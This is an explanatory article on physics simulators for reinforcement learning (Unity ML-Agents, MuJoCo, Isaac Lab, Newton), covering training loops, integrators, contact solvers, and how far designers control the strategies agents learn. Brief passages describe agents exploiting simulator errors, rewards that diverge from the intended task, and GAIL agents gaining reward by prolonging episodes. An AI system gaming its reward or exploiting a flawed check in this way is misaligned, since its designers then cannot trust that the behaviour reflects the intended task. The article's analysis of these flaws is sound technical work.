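# Physics simulations for training embodied AI agents, and how far their designers control the strategies that emerge

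## What is a simulated physics environment, and how does an agent learn in one?

A simulated physics environment is a computer model of a small physical world, with a floor, some objects and at least one body that a learning system controls. The learning system and its body together form an embodied agent. The body may be a ball, a cartoon humanoid or an accurate copy of a real robot arm. Researchers train agents in these environments by trial and error, to study the simulated behaviour itself or to transfer it to a real machine.

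Inside the simulation, a physics engine computes how the bodies move and collide from one moment to the next. A game engine such as Unity combines a physics engine with graphics, scenes and scripted rules. Unity's makers publish ML-Agents, an open-source toolkit that connects Unity scenes to learning algorithms. Juliani, Berges and colleagues (2018), in *Unity*, use "environment" for the space in which an agent acts and "simulator" for the platform that computes it. In the theory of learning, "environment" has a wider meaning. It covers everything the agent interacts with in training, including the simulated world, its rules, the reward and the conditions that end a run. The wider sense suits a discussion of control because the designer (a person, a team or sometimes another program) writes most of those parts.

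### One pass through the training loop

Unity's *Making a New Learning Environment*, a tutorial for ML-Agents, describes one of the simplest useful examples. A ball and a cube sit on a flat platform, and the ball has to learn to roll to the cube without falling off the edge. The designer sets up the scene and writes a short script but doesn't program the rolling, which the ball learns through a loop that repeats many thousands of times.

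The loop starts with an observation of eight numbers, which the script passes to the agent: three coordinates for the cube, three for the ball, and the ball's speed along each of the two horizontal axes. The agent then chooses an action using its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Here the policy is a small neural network with two layers of 128 units. It outputs two numbers, one push along each horizontal axis, which the script multiplies by ten and applies to the ball as a force. Before training, the network's settings are random, so the pushes are aimless.

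Next the physics engine advances the world by one time step, a small slice of simulated time. It computes where the ball goes from the force, the ball's mass and speed, gravity and the contact with the floor. The script keeps checking the distance between the centres of the ball and the cube. Once it falls below 1.42 units, the agent receives a reward of 1.0 and the episode ends. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end condition. The episode also ends, with no reward, if the ball drops below the level of the platform or too much time passes.

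To reset the scene, the script then moves the cube to a random spot in an eight-by-eight-unit square. If the ball fell, the script also puts it back in the middle at rest. After a success, the ball keeps its position and speed.

Even a script this short has consequences that its writers may not have considered. The ball and cube are each one unit across, so they do not touch when their centres are 1.42 units apart, and the ball can earn the full reward with a visible gap between them. The reward zone also covers about a tenth of the square in which the cube reappears, so roughly one in ten episodes that start from the middle earn the reward immediately, whatever the policy does. This doesn't matter for a tutorial, but the script trains the agent to "come within 1.42 units of the cube's centre", which is a different task from "touch the cube".

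The last step changes the policy. Reinforcement learning is the general name for methods that adjust a policy so as to raise the total reward it collects, and the tutorial uses a common one, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, set out its steps. The current policy runs for a while and the program records every state, action and reward. For each recorded step the program computes an "advantage":

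advantage = (discounted reward that followed) − (reward that a value function had predicted from that state)

The value function is a learned estimate of how much reward is still to come. Suppose it predicted 0.6 for a ball at a certain spot, and the reward that followed came to 0.9. The difference, +0.3, is the advantage, and the program changes the policy to make the pushes the ball received there more likely in similar situations. A negative advantage makes them less likely. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one, since a large change based on a small sample can ruin what the agent has learned. The program then corrects the value function using the same record, and the loop starts again. In Unity's settings, the program runs an update after every 100 recorded decisions and stops training after at most 500,000 steps.

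Nothing in this procedure refers to balls or cubes. It handles numbers, and Heess and colleagues used it to train simulated walkers and humanoids.

### The environment as five quantities

The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process, often written as a tuple, (S, A, P, R, γ). *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's usual textbook, covers it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*.

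| Symbol | Meaning | In the ball example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | the states the world can be in | position, speed and spin of the ball; position of the cube | the designer picks the objects, the engine tracks their motion |
| A | the actions open to the agent | two horizontal forces | the designer |
| P | the transition rule: the probability P(s′ \| s, a) of next state s′ after action a in state s | how the ball moves under a given force | the physics engine, using masses, friction and a force scale that the designer set |
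| R | the reward | 1.0 within 1.42 units of the cube, otherwise 0 | the designer |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | 0.99 | the designer, in the training settings |

So the physics engine supplies only one of the five, P, and even for that the designer has to provide numbers. Newer software for robot learning divides the work the same way. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which users assemble observations, rewards and events from building blocks, and a separate engine called MuJoCo Warp computes the motion.

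The discount factor looks like a technicality but shapes behaviour. Training tries to raise the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a ball that gets its reward on the tenth decision has a return of 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, while one that gets it on the hundredth has a return of about 0.37. Training therefore favours the faster ball, even though both collect a reward of exactly 1.0 and no line of the script rewards speed.

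The designer also writes a rule for starting states and chooses the observations, neither of which has a letter in the tuple. In the ball example, the reset script is the rule for starting states. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) adds this rule as a sixth item, μ. The eight numbers the policy observes leave out the ball's spin and vertical speed, so the policy works from less than the full state.

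Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, even a robot's own motors and joints. By this rule, the ball belongs to the environment, and the agent is only the part that chooses the pushes. The computation of reward is also outside the agent because it defines the task.

### Why researchers train in simulation

Agents are trained in simulation mainly because learning by trial and error takes so much experience. Juliani and colleagues estimate that some methods need up to billions of samples. They note that a simulation often runs orders of magnitude faster than the physical world, and that many copies can run in parallel.

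On current hardware the copies matter a great deal. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, timed seven simulators on one consumer graphics card. With Isaac Lab, a framework from the chip maker NVIDIA, the card ran 32,768 copies of a robot arm and computed 1.85 million physics steps per second across all of them. Each step covered a hundredth of a second, so one second of computing gave about five hours of arm movement. A single copy, though, advanced by only about 56 steps in that second, which is slower than a real arm. The whole gain came from the number of copies. (The timing left out graphics and learning, so actual training is slower than this.)

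Training in simulation can also avoid the cost and danger of training on real robots. *Isaac Lab* (NVIDIA, 2025) notes that real robot data are expensive and slow to collect, and that high-speed collisions or hardware failures endanger both equipment and people. An untrained policy adds to the danger because it moves at random. Simulations are also easier to reset, since a script only has to overwrite a few coordinates, while in the real world somebody has to fetch the ball after every fall.

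That overwriting is possible because the simulator holds the true state in memory. A real robot has to estimate the cube's position from a camera, whereas the ball's script reads the exact position. Isaac Lab lets learning code directly read and write the simulation state on the graphics card. NVIDIA says Isaac Lab's predecessor, Isaac Gym, cut training for complex robot tasks from days to hours by keeping the whole training loop on the card.

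A simulation can also give different results from identical starts. Zhang and colleagues tested this by rolling a steel ball down a slope into a stack of 27 small cubes. They ran 16 copies from the same starting state, with all deliberate randomness switched off. In two of the simulators, Genesis and MJX, every copy ended the same way. In Isaac Lab, the cubes of one copy lay on average 4.2 centimetres, about two cube widths, from the best-matching cubes of another, although repeating the whole batch gave the same spread of results. The copies probably differed because parallel processors add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding, and collisions then magnify the difference. The test covered only one scene on one machine, but it means that P can involve chance even where the designer put none in.

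### Self-play and emergent strategies

Suppose two balls race for the same cube and only the first to arrive earns the reward. In self-play, each ball trains against a current or past copy of itself. Altmann and colleagues observe that each agent's environment includes the other agents, whose policy updates affect how well its own policy does. The transition rule each ball faces therefore changes even though the designer alters nothing. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, in which teams of hiders and seekers compete, is the best-known example in a physics simulation.

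Hide-and-seek is also a standard example of "emergence", which has several definitions. Altmann and colleagues cite a strict one, under which an emergent property can't be predicted from the simpler parts of a system or reduced to them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies the term to behaviour of a whole group that no member shows alone, and treats tool use by individual agents as a separate topic. For embodied agents, it is more useful to call a strategy emergent if it is a recognisable way of pursuing reward that nobody programmed or directly rewarded. This definition covers single agents as well as groups, and leaves whether anybody predicted the strategy as a separate question to investigate.

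In Unity's tutorial, braking is a small example of an emergent strategy, because the script gives the ball no reward for slowing down near the cube. But the designers expected this behavior, and included the ball's speed among the observations so that the agent could avoid overshooting the cube and rolling off.

Heess and colleagues trained three simulated bodies on obstacle courses, with a program generating a new course for each episode. They rewarded mainly forward speed, with a small penalty for effort and some terms for posture or for staying on the track. A two-legged walker learned to jump over gaps, clear hurdles nearly as tall as its body and crouch under platforms. The reward included no term for jumping or crouching, and the skills appeared again when the team repeated training from different random starting points.

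### Three claims about the designer's control

Did the designers control what that walker learned? The question runs together three claims that can come apart:

1. The designer limits which strategies are possible.
2. The designer decides which of the possible strategies the agent learns.
3. The designer can predict, before training, which strategy that will be.

The claim about limits is close to true by definition, because a policy can choose only from A, and P fixes what each choice does. If the only actions are horizontal pushes on a ball on a flat floor, no amount of training will make the ball jump. But designers may not know where the limits lie. P is whatever the engine computes, including its errors, so some strategies that would be impossible in the real world may work in the simulation.

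A designer can limit an agent's options without deciding its strategy, because many policies usually fit within the limits. For example, the ball can roll to the cube in a straight line or in an arc. The reward, discount factor, observations and starting states all favour some policies over others, but so do the learning algorithm and luck. Good evidence that the designer decides the strategy would be an experiment that changes one element, keeps the others fixed and reliably produces a different strategy each time. The obstacle courses provide some of this evidence, because Heess and colleagues kept the reward for each body the same across terrains and relied on the terrain to bring out different skills.

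The reward is the designer's most obvious means of deciding an agent's strategy, but Sutton and Barto recommend that it express only what the designer wants achieved, not how. In their example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. Heess and colleagues add that carefully handcrafted rewards are brittle, and that a slight change to one can produce unexpected behaviour. Designers who follow this advice deliberately give up some control over the agent's strategy.

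A designer could set every number in an environment, and so determine the outcome completely, but still be unable to predict it before the training run ends. This is normal with several agents, according to Altmann and colleagues, because designers can simulate the outcome of joint actions but cannot work backwards from a joint goal to the right action for each agent. Designers can also predict an outcome in part. Heess and colleagues describe their hurdles as obstacles to jump or climb over, so they evidently expected one or the other, and training determined which it was and how the movement looked. However, that description appeared in the same paper as the results, and a forecast is only convincing if somebody wrote it down before the run.

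## How does a physics engine compute motion, and where is it wrong?

A physics engine stores the position and velocity of every simulated body and advances them in time steps, typically between a thousandth and a fiftieth of a second long. In each step it adds up forces, finds the bodies that touch, calculates how hard they push on each other, and updates velocities and positions. Most of the errors in the transition rule P arise because the engine evaluates forces and contacts only once per step and solves the contact problem approximately.

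### One time step

*Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) divides a simulation step into detecting collisions, calculating contact forces, and integration, which turns forces into new velocities and positions. One example is a one-kilogram ball at rest on a floor, simulated with a time step h of 0.02 seconds.

The engine adds up every force except contact, including gravity, motors, springs, drag and whatever push the policy has chosen. Here only gravity acts. Without a floor, the ball would end the step with a "free velocity" of:

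v_free = v + h × F/m = 0 + 0.02 × (−9.81) ≈ −0.196 m/s

To detect collisions, the engine first discards pairs of bodies that are too far apart to touch. For each remaining pair, it computes the gap between the two shapes or, if they overlap, the shortest move that would separate them. The usual algorithms need convex shapes, which have no dents or holes. The *Computation* chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, an engine popular in robotics research, explains that the engine draws a detailed shape as designed but uses its convex hull for collisions. A simulated cup therefore looks hollow, but a marble can't fall into it unless the designer builds the cup from several convex pieces.

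Next, the engine looks for a contact impulse λ (a force multiplied by the length of the step) that stops the bodies from moving into each other:

v_new = v_free + λ/m

For the ball, an upward impulse of 0.196 newton-seconds cancels the fall exactly. A single contact like this is easy to compute, but in a stack of boxes or a hand closed around a tool, the push at each contact changes the push needed at all the others.

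Finally, the engine moves the ball by h × v_new, which is zero, so the ball stays where it was. The order of these steps varies slightly; MuJoCo, for example, detects collisions before it adds up the forces. If a simulation's numbers become invalid or extremely large, MuJoCo resets the state, issues a warning and continues.

### How a ball passes through a wall

Most robotics simulators advance time by a fixed step and check for overlapping objects at each one. Le Lidec and colleagues explain that they do this, rather than calculate the exact moment of the next collision and stop there, because predicting collisions is intractable in complex scenes. If an object is in front of a wall at one check and behind it at the next, the simulator detects no collision and the object passes through the wall, an error programmers call tunnelling.

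Suppose a ball 0.1 metres wide flies at 20 metres per second towards a wall 0.1 metres thick. The two overlap whenever the ball's centre is within 0.1 metres of the wall's middle, which makes a zone 0.2 metres deep. With a step of 0.02 seconds, the ball moves 0.4 metres at a time:

chance of missing the wall = 1 − 0.2/0.4 = 0.5

The ball therefore passes through the wall undetected from half of all starting positions. From another quarter, the engine first detects the overlap when the ball's centre is already past the middle of the wall. The shortest way out is then on the far side, and a simple engine pushes the ball that way. The ball bounces correctly from only the remaining quarter.

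The ball moves 0.1 metres in each 0.005-second step, so it can't jump the zone, and the engine always detects the overlap before the ball's centre passes the middle. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the engine would still detect every ball, but half of them too late to send back.

The shorter step takes four times as much computing. Designers can also thicken the walls or cap the speed of objects, and some engines offer continuous collision detection, which checks the whole path between two positions. The usual abbreviation, CCD, can mislead MuJoCo users because MuJoCo's manual uses it for *convex* collision detection, which only checks positions.

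### Energy from nowhere

Integration can also go wrong when nothing touches anything. Take a one-kilogram mass on a frictionless spring, at distance x from its resting point, with angular frequency ω (the spring's natural rate of oscillation) of 10 per second. The spring accelerates the mass by −ω²x, and the energy should stay constant:

E = ½v² + ½ω²x²

The simplest method, explicit Euler, computes the new position and the new velocity from the old values of both:

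x_new = x + h × v

v_new = v − h × ω²x

Put these into the energy formula, and the terms containing x times v cancel. What remains is:

E_new = (1 + h²ω²) × E

With a step of 0.02 seconds, hω is 0.2 and the energy grows by a factor of 1.04 at every step. After one second, or 50 steps, numerical error alone has multiplied the mass's energy by 1.04⁵⁰, or about 7.1. A step one-tenth as long reduces the gain to about 22% per second but doesn't remove it.

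Semi-implicit Euler changes one symbol. It updates the velocity first and then moves the mass at the new velocity:

v_new = v − h × ω²x

x_new = x + h × v_new

With semi-implicit Euler, the quantity E − ½hω²xv stays exactly constant from step to step. The extra term changes sign as the mass swings back and forth and never exceeds a tenth of E in this example, so the energy stays within about 11% of a fixed value however long the simulation runs. Each step takes the same amount of computation as explicit Euler. MuJoCo's developers call semi-implicit Euler "strictly better" and don't offer the explicit version.

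The guarantee fails once hω reaches 2. This happens at a step of 0.2 seconds for this spring, but at 0.002 seconds for a stiff one with ω = 1,000. Stiff springs are common in robot simulations because a motor that holds a joint at a set position behaves like one.

Semi-implicit Euler also fails on some other motions, even at ordinary settings. In one of MuJoCo's sample scenes, an egg-shaped body rolls down a slope and its computed motion quickly diverges, but implicit methods, which estimate the forces at the end of the step, handle it well. Another scene, a complicated pendulum, diverges under the recommended integrator, loses energy under a more fully implicit one, and conserves energy well only under the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the forces four times per step. In September 2026 the developers introduced an integrator, which they describe as still under development,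 that keeps stiff springs stable at much longer steps but adds damping.

### Rigid contact and soft contact

Three laws govern contact between rigid bodies in the account that Le Lidec and colleagues give. The first, the Signorini condition, lets bodies push but never pull, and only while they are not moving apart:

λ_N ≥ 0, c_N ≥ 0, and λ_N × c_N = 0

where λ_N is the push perpendicular to the surface and c_N the speed at which the bodies separate. Coulomb's law limits friction to μλ_N, the friction coefficient times that push, in every direction along the surface. Drawn as a diagram, the permitted forces fill a cone. The maximum dissipation principle adds that friction on a sliding body must oppose the sliding.

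Together the laws form a non-linear complementarity problem (NCP). This is hard to solve because the forces at a contact depend on whether it sticks, slides or separates, which in turn depends on the forces, so most engines solve an easier problem instead.

Bullet, an open-source engine from computer graphics, and NVIDIA's PhysX both replace the friction cone with a pyramid. The traditional way to solve the resulting problem is projected Gauss-Seidel. It starts from a guess, then corrects the force at one contact at a time, assuming the forces at the others are right and limiting each result to the permitted range. It goes through the contacts in repeated rounds. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) notes that Bullet may stop after a fixed number of rounds, before it has reached a solution. Bullet then relies on a spring-like correction to push overlapping bodies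 apart.

Correcting an overlap between bodies can itself add energy. To undo a one-centimetre overlap in a single step of 0.02 seconds, an engine has to separate the bodies at half a metre per second, and they fly apart unless something removes that speed. Agents can learn to exploit such errors.

MuJoCo gives up the first law instead. Its solver minimizes the deviation from free motion plus a penalty for breaking the contact constraints. This problem is convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point, which makes it much easier to solve reliably. But the contacts become soft, so an object must sink slightly into the floor before the floor supports it. Developers of other simulators have made the same trade-off. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* describes it as tolerating small, controlled violations in return for stability at long time steps.

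*Modeling the Frictional Contact of Continuum Robots with Environments* (2026) classes MuJoCo's method as "penalty-based", which can mislead because MuJoCo's solver takes other forces into account when it computes the contact force. A plain penalty method computes the contact force from only the overlap and the speed, so it is always correcting the previous step's error.

| Contact model | Example engines | No push between separating bodies | Equal friction limit in all directions | Friction opposes sliding |
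|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | PhysX, Bullet | yes | no | no |
| Convex (cone complementarity) | MuJoCo, Drake | no | yes | yes |
| RaiSim's own model | RaiSim | yes | yes | no |
| Full non-linear problem | Dojo | yes | yes | yes |

Solvers for the full problem (the last row) have weaker guarantees of finding an answer, and some take longer. Le Lidec and colleagues conclude that every existing method compromises accuracy, robustness or speed.

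### What the compromises do to a simulation

Le Lidec and colleagues rewrote the solvers in one shared code base to compare the methods fairly, so their results don't measure the finished engines. When they slid a cube along a flat plane, it drifted sideways under the friction pyramid. This happened because a four-sided pyramid permits about 41% more friction along its diagonals than along its axes, and the maximum dissipation principle biases the friction force towards those diagonals.

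With the convex model, the cube stayed on course but bounced, and it lost energy at the wrong rate. In this model a sliding body feels the floor before touching it, at a height of:

gap = h × μ × sliding speed

At 2 metres per second with a friction coefficient of 0.5, this error is one millimetre for a step of 0.001 seconds and two centimetres for a step of 0.02 seconds. The error is proportional to the length of the step.

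In another test, the team stacked a 1,000-kilogram cube on a one-gram cube. The solvers that handle one contact at a time reached their limit of 10,000 iterations without finding a solution and produced unrealistic motion, while methods that solve all the contacts together handled the stack. Few scenes contain a mass ratio of a million, but accuracy fell steadily as the ratio grew. PhysX now has a newer solver, temporal Gauss-Seidel, that addresses this weakness. A user in the forum thread *Differences between PGS ad TGS solvers* quotes its documentation as saying that it converges dramatically better and handles high mass ratios better.

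MuJoCo's developers dispute that soft contact is an error. They regard rigid and convex models as two different approximations to reality, and argue that real materials do deform, especially the soft pads on robots' hands and feet. Le Lidec and colleagues reply that MuJoCo doesn't take its softness from the material. It adds a small fraction of a matrix that describes how easily the bodies move at their contacts, and they call this a numerical trick with no physical justification. The developers' argument is strongest where someone has measured a material and adjusted MuJoCo's contact settings to match. It gives little support to a designer who keeps the defaults. The softness can also be large. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of simulated robot hands, cites a test that dropped a model of the Atlas humanoid robot. The robot sank tens of millimetres into the floor in MuJoCo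 but stayed above it in Dojo.

The contact method matters more for some tasks than others. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot, Solo-12, walking under a controller that constantly replans its steps. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the contact method hardly affected the robot's speed, because its feet mostly stuck where they landed. On bumpy ground with a coefficient of 0.3, the feet slipped and the speed differed clearly between methods. The test shows that the same controller can behave differently under different solvers, and that problems should be expected when contacts slip. It doesn't show that training would find different strategies, because Solo-12 followed a planned controller rather than a learned policy.

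### Thousands of copies at once

MuJoCo runs on an ordinary processor and is designed to finish a single step quickly. MuJoCo Warp, a version that Google DeepMind and NVIDIA maintain together, runs on NVIDIA's graphics cards and is designed to complete the most steps per second across all its simulated worlds. The designer sets the number of worlds, and the program stores each quantity, such as the speed of a joint, in a table with an entry for every world. The card's many small processors then apply the same calculation to different worlds at the same time. Each world can have its own masses, friction and object shapes. According to MuJoCo's guide, a single step takes longer in MuJoCo Warp than in ordinary MuJoCo, so ordinary MuJoCo remains better for controlling a robot live.

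One drawback is that memory is fixed, so the designer has to set limits on the number of contacts and constraints before training starts. Lower limits run faster, but when a simulation exceeds them, the result is "undefined behavior", in the guide's words, and the physics becomes unpredictable. The worlds also share one pool of contacts, so a pile-up in some worlds could use up the space that another needs. MuJoCo Warp prints warnings when limits are exceeded, but printing them can slow the simulation badly, and users can switch them off. A designer who does that and never checks the overflow record may train an agent partly on broken physics without noticing.

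Designers can also speed up a simulation by using fewer solver rounds or longer time steps. According to the guide, too few rounds can make the simulation inaccurate or unstable. In an example from NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics*, a robot arm learns to pick up a cube in a simulation with time steps of 1/120 of a second, each split into two substeps, and at most 20 rounds per solve. At these settings, the 20-metre-per-second ball from earlier would move about eight centimetres per substep, so the simulation would detect its collision.

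None of this makes graphics cards inherently inaccurate. Le Lidec and colleagues accept that less accurate samples are useful for reinforcement learning as long as the error is under control, but designers need to be able to see that error. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that the paper on Isaac Gym never uses the word "penetration". Isaac Lab's contact sensor reports force, duration and an average contact point, but doesn't measure contact quality.

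Even on an ordinary processor, MuJoCo guarantees identical results only within one version and on the same type of hardware. Repeating a training run after a software update may therefore produce different motion from the first collisions onwards.

### MuJoCo, Newton and Isaac Lab in 2026

MuJoCo Warp was officially released with MuJoCo 3.5.0 on 12 February 2026, according to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026). MuJoCo 3.11.0 followed less than six months later, on 27 July, and added a feature for simulating conveyor belts and treadmills.

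Newton is a newer open-source project that NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research founded under the Linux Foundation. The framework includes several solvers, including MuJoCo Warp and Disney Research's Kamino, which handles mechanisms whose parts form closed loops, such as legs with parallel linkages. Other solvers handle cables, cloth and loose ground. NVIDIA announced version 1.0 at GTC 2026. By version 6.2.0, Isaac Sim, the simulation platform on which NVIDIA built Isaac Lab, included Newton 1.6.1, according to NVIDIA's *Release notes*.

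Isaac Lab can now run the same task on different physics engines. In the version 3.0 documentation, *Physics Backends* still lists PhysX as the stable default and Newton as beta. The notes for version 3.0's second beta release, *v3.0.0 beta2*, warn of further breaking changes before the final release.

The published speed-ups are the developers' own figures. NVIDIA claims that MuJoCo Warp is 252 times faster for locomotion and 475 times faster for manipulation than MJX, an earlier version of MuJoCo for graphics cards and similar chips. NVIDIA's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation* gave speed-ups of 152 and 313 times for Newton's beta, on a different card. These figures compare members of the MuJoCo family, so they don't show how far Newton is ahead of its rivals. The same article claimed a gain of up to 65% over PhysX on tasks where a robot hand turns an object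 in its grip. This much smaller gain is more relevant to a team that already trains on PhysX.

Isaac Lab's *Solver Comparison* warns that contact, friction and stabilisation differ enough between engines that a task usually needs retuning after a switch. NVIDIA's announcement makes the switch sound simpler, saying that the task, observations, rewards and learning code stay identical and only the simulation backend changes. The shape of the friction limit also depends on a setting. Newton's MuJoCo solver uses the pyramid by default, but the robot-arm example selects the cone. Changing the engine changes P, even if the designer keeps the same reward and objects.

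## How is a training environment built in Unity?

Unity normally uses NVIDIA's PhysX to compute motion and collisions, and a designer can build a working environment without opening the physics settings, as in the rolling-ball tutorial. Some of that environment's design choices come from the tutorial and others from the software's defaults.

### The scene and its physics

A Unity project contains scenes, and a scene contains GameObjects, which can be anything in the simulated world, visible or not. Components give a GameObject its properties, such as a shape to draw, a camera or a script. Unity's tutorial starts with a plane called Floor at the origin, a cube called Target at (3, 0.5, 3) and a sphere called RollerAgent at (0, 0.5, 0). The middle number is the height of the object's centre, so the ball and the cube rest on the floor. The plane is ten units square, and the cube later reappears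 within the central eight-by-eight square, so its centre stays at least one unit from the edge. The designer sets these sizes, which determine how much room the ball has to stop.

A collider is the shape that the physics engine uses to detect contact, and Unity adds one automatically to each of these basic objects. A Rigidbody component makes an object move under forces. The tutorial adds a Rigidbody only to the sphere, so the cube would not move even if the sphere hit it hard. But the sphere rarely touches the cube, because the episode ends while there is still a gap between them. The cube's collider matters mainly when the cube reappears overlapping the sphere and the engine has to push the sphere out.

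The tutorial leaves the ball's mass at one, and it never mentions friction or the physics step. Unity's usual defaults are a friction coefficient of 0.6 and a step of 0.02 seconds. Friction makes the ball roll rather than slide, so part of each push goes into spin. For a solid ball of mass m under a horizontal force F:

acceleration when rolling = F / (1.4 × m)

friction coefficient needed to roll = (2/7) × F / (m × g)

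The largest push along one axis is 10, which accelerates a rolling ball at about 7.1 units per second squared. To roll without slipping, the ball needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.29 under this push and 0.41 under full pushes along both axes together, so the default of 0.6 is enough. On a frictionless floor, a push of 10 would accelerate the ball at 10. A designer who accepts the default friction therefore gets a ball that accelerates about 30% less than it would without friction.

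By default, Unity also caps a Rigidbody's spin at 7 radians per second, so a ball with a radius of 0.5 can't roll faster than 3.5 units per second. Above that speed the ball slides, friction works against the push, and the acceleration drops to about 4.1.

### The Agent script

The designer then writes a script based on ML-Agents' Agent class, a template with three main methods to fill in. One resets the scene, one collects the observations, and one applies the action and assigns the reward. An object called the Academy runs the training loop for every agent in the scene by calling these methods in a fixed order, which Unity's *Designing a Learning Environment* describes.

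**Observations.** The tutorial's rule of thumb is to include whatever the designer would need to calculate a solution by hand, which leads to the eight numbers for position and speed. The designer could have used a camera image instead, or ray casts, which detect what lies along a line from the agent. Unity's *ML-Agents Theory* warns against confusing observations with the full state, and gives the example of a medic in a war game who shouldn't know about an enemy in hiding. If the script passed on the enemy's coordinates anyway, the medic could learn to avoid ambushes that no player could have seen. ML-Agents can also supply several past observations together or give the policy a memory, but the tutorial does neither, so its policy uses only the current observation.

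**Actions.** The policy outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, which are multiplied by ten to set the push on the ball. The multiplier is a variable called forceMultiplier, which the designer can change in the Unity Editor without editing the code. The ball has no brake, so the policy can slow it only by pushing against its direction of motion.

ML-Agents can add to the reward that the script assigns. It can reward curiosity, measured by the error in a network's prediction of the next observation, or resemblance to recorded demonstrations. The tutorial uses neither, so the ball earns nothing until it first comes near the cube. It can still learn because the platform is small and random pushes sometimes bring it close enough.

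**End conditions.** Falling ends the episode, so the agent can earn no more reward in it, but there is no separate negative reward. The tutorial also mentions a time-out, but its steps don't include setting one. To add it, the designer would have to set the Max Step property to a positive value. Without a time-out, a ball that stopped in a corner could stay there for the rest of the training run if the policy no longer pushed it.

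Reaching the cube ends the episode with the full reward, so the reward doesn't penalise a fast arrival, and the discount factor favours one. But the script's reset rule lets the ball keep its speed after reaching the cube, so the next episode can begin with the ball heading for the edge with little room to brake. The policy then has to learn to recover from the speed it built up in the previous episode. This is an inference from the script rather than a measured result.

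### Decisions, copies and the trainer

The Decision Requester component sets how often the policy chooses an action. The tutorial sets its Decision Period to 10, so the policy chooses a new push every tenth physics step, or every 0.2 seconds at the default step length. By default, the agent repeats its last action between decisions, so one decision can change a rolling ball's speed by up to 1.4 units per second along each axis. Unity notes that this interval strongly affects training time and success, and that a longer one speeds up training in this simple case because the algorithm has fewer decisions to consider.

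The interval between decisions also changes how strongly training favours speed, because the discount factor of 0.99 applies once per decision. A one-second delay reduces the return by about 5% at five decisions per second and by about 40% at fifty. A designer who shortens the interval to get finer control therefore also penalises delay much more heavily, unless the discount factor changes too.

Unity recommends controlling the ball with the arrow keys before training the agent. This catches errors in the script and shows the designer what the ball can do.

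To speed up training, the designer can put many copies of the floor, cube and ball into one scene. The script measures positions from the centre of each copy, so the same code works in all of them. Agents with the same behaviour name share one policy and pool their experience. The designer also chooses the spacing between copies, which matters because if two floors touched, a ball could roll onto the neighbouring floor instead of falling. A command-line option can also run several instances of Unity at once.

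The learning algorithm runs outside Unity, in a Python program that the designer starts with a settings file. A communication link carries observations to Python and actions back. For each update, the program splits the 100 recorded decisions into batches of ten and goes through them three times, so it adjusts the network 30 times using about 20 simulated seconds of rolling. The limit of 500,000 steps is about 28 hours of simulated time for a single ball. After training, the designer can add the network to the Unity project as a file, and the ball then runs without Python.

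### Two changes to the tutorial, worked out on paper

The predictions below cover what would happen if the designer changed one of these decisions. They are based on the script and the numbers above, and a training run might turn out differently.

If the designer deletes the lines that end the episode when the ball falls, and sets no time limit, the ball drops forever, because only a new episode puts it back. The rest of the training data are then worthless. Setting a time limit with Max Step fixes this, though the agent still makes many decisions while the ball is falling. The agent has no reason to drop the ball, because it gets no reward after the ball falls.

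A designer might instead put the ball back in the middle without ending the episode or moving the cube. Falling off the platform could then be the faster way to reach the cube. Suppose the cube is at −4 along one axis, and the ball is near the opposite edge, at 4.5, moving outwards at 2 units per second. Braking, turning round and reaching the reward zone takes about 1.9 seconds at full push. Accelerating over the edge, dropping below the floor and reaching the zone from the middle takes about 1.4 seconds. (From rest at the same spot, the two routes would take about equally long.) Falling adds only 2 or 3% to the return, so the agent might never learn to do this, but the rules would favour it.

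If the designer keeps the original ending but hides the ball's speed, the policy receives six numbers. For given positions of the ball and cube, these are the same whether the ball is at rest or rolling towards the edge at 3 units per second, so the policy has to treat both cases the same way. An extra second takes away 5% of the reward and a fall takes away all of it, so training should favour pushing inwards whenever the ball is near an edge, even if it is at rest and the cube lies further along that edge. If the designer also supplied past observations, the policy could work out the speed from successive positions, and most of this caution should disappear.

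GAIL, one of Unity's methods for learning from demonstrations, gives an agent positive reward for behaving like an expert. Unity's documentation notes that the agent can collect more of this reward by staying alive, which conflicts with tasks where reaching the goal ends the episode.

### The argument for game engines

Juliani and colleagues, who worked for Unity, observed that learning algorithms had become too capable for many of their test environments. Most games in the standard Atari collection, for example, no longer distinguished good algorithms from better ones. New environments take time and specialist knowledge to build, so researchers need a tool that makes building them easier.

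"Unity: A General Platform for Intelligent Agents" distinguishes four sources of difficulty: what the agent senses, the physics, the logic of the task, and other agents. Go is hard only in its logic. A robot simulator such as MuJoCo can simulate difficult physics, but the paper describes its graphics as limited, and it compiles its models before a run, which makes it awkward to create and destroy objects during a game. The paper argues that a modern game engine can supply all four kinds of difficulty because game developers already need them. It classifies only Unity as a "general platform", but acknowledges that a rival such as Unreal could qualify if someone added the interfaces that AI research needs.

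Another argument for Unity is that it gives researchers control during training. A researcher using a finished game mostly has to accept it as it is. In Unity, a script can change the gravity at intervals or add obstacles once the agent reaches a certain level. Researchers can test the effect of a designer's choice by changing one property and leaving the others alone.

The classification favors platforms that can run many kinds of environments, such as Unity. It doesn't measure how accurate the physics is, and a team that only wants a robot to walk has little use for a platform that can also run a strategy game. The text also dates from 2020, before the current generation of simulators that run on graphics cards.

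### How Google DeepMind has used Unity

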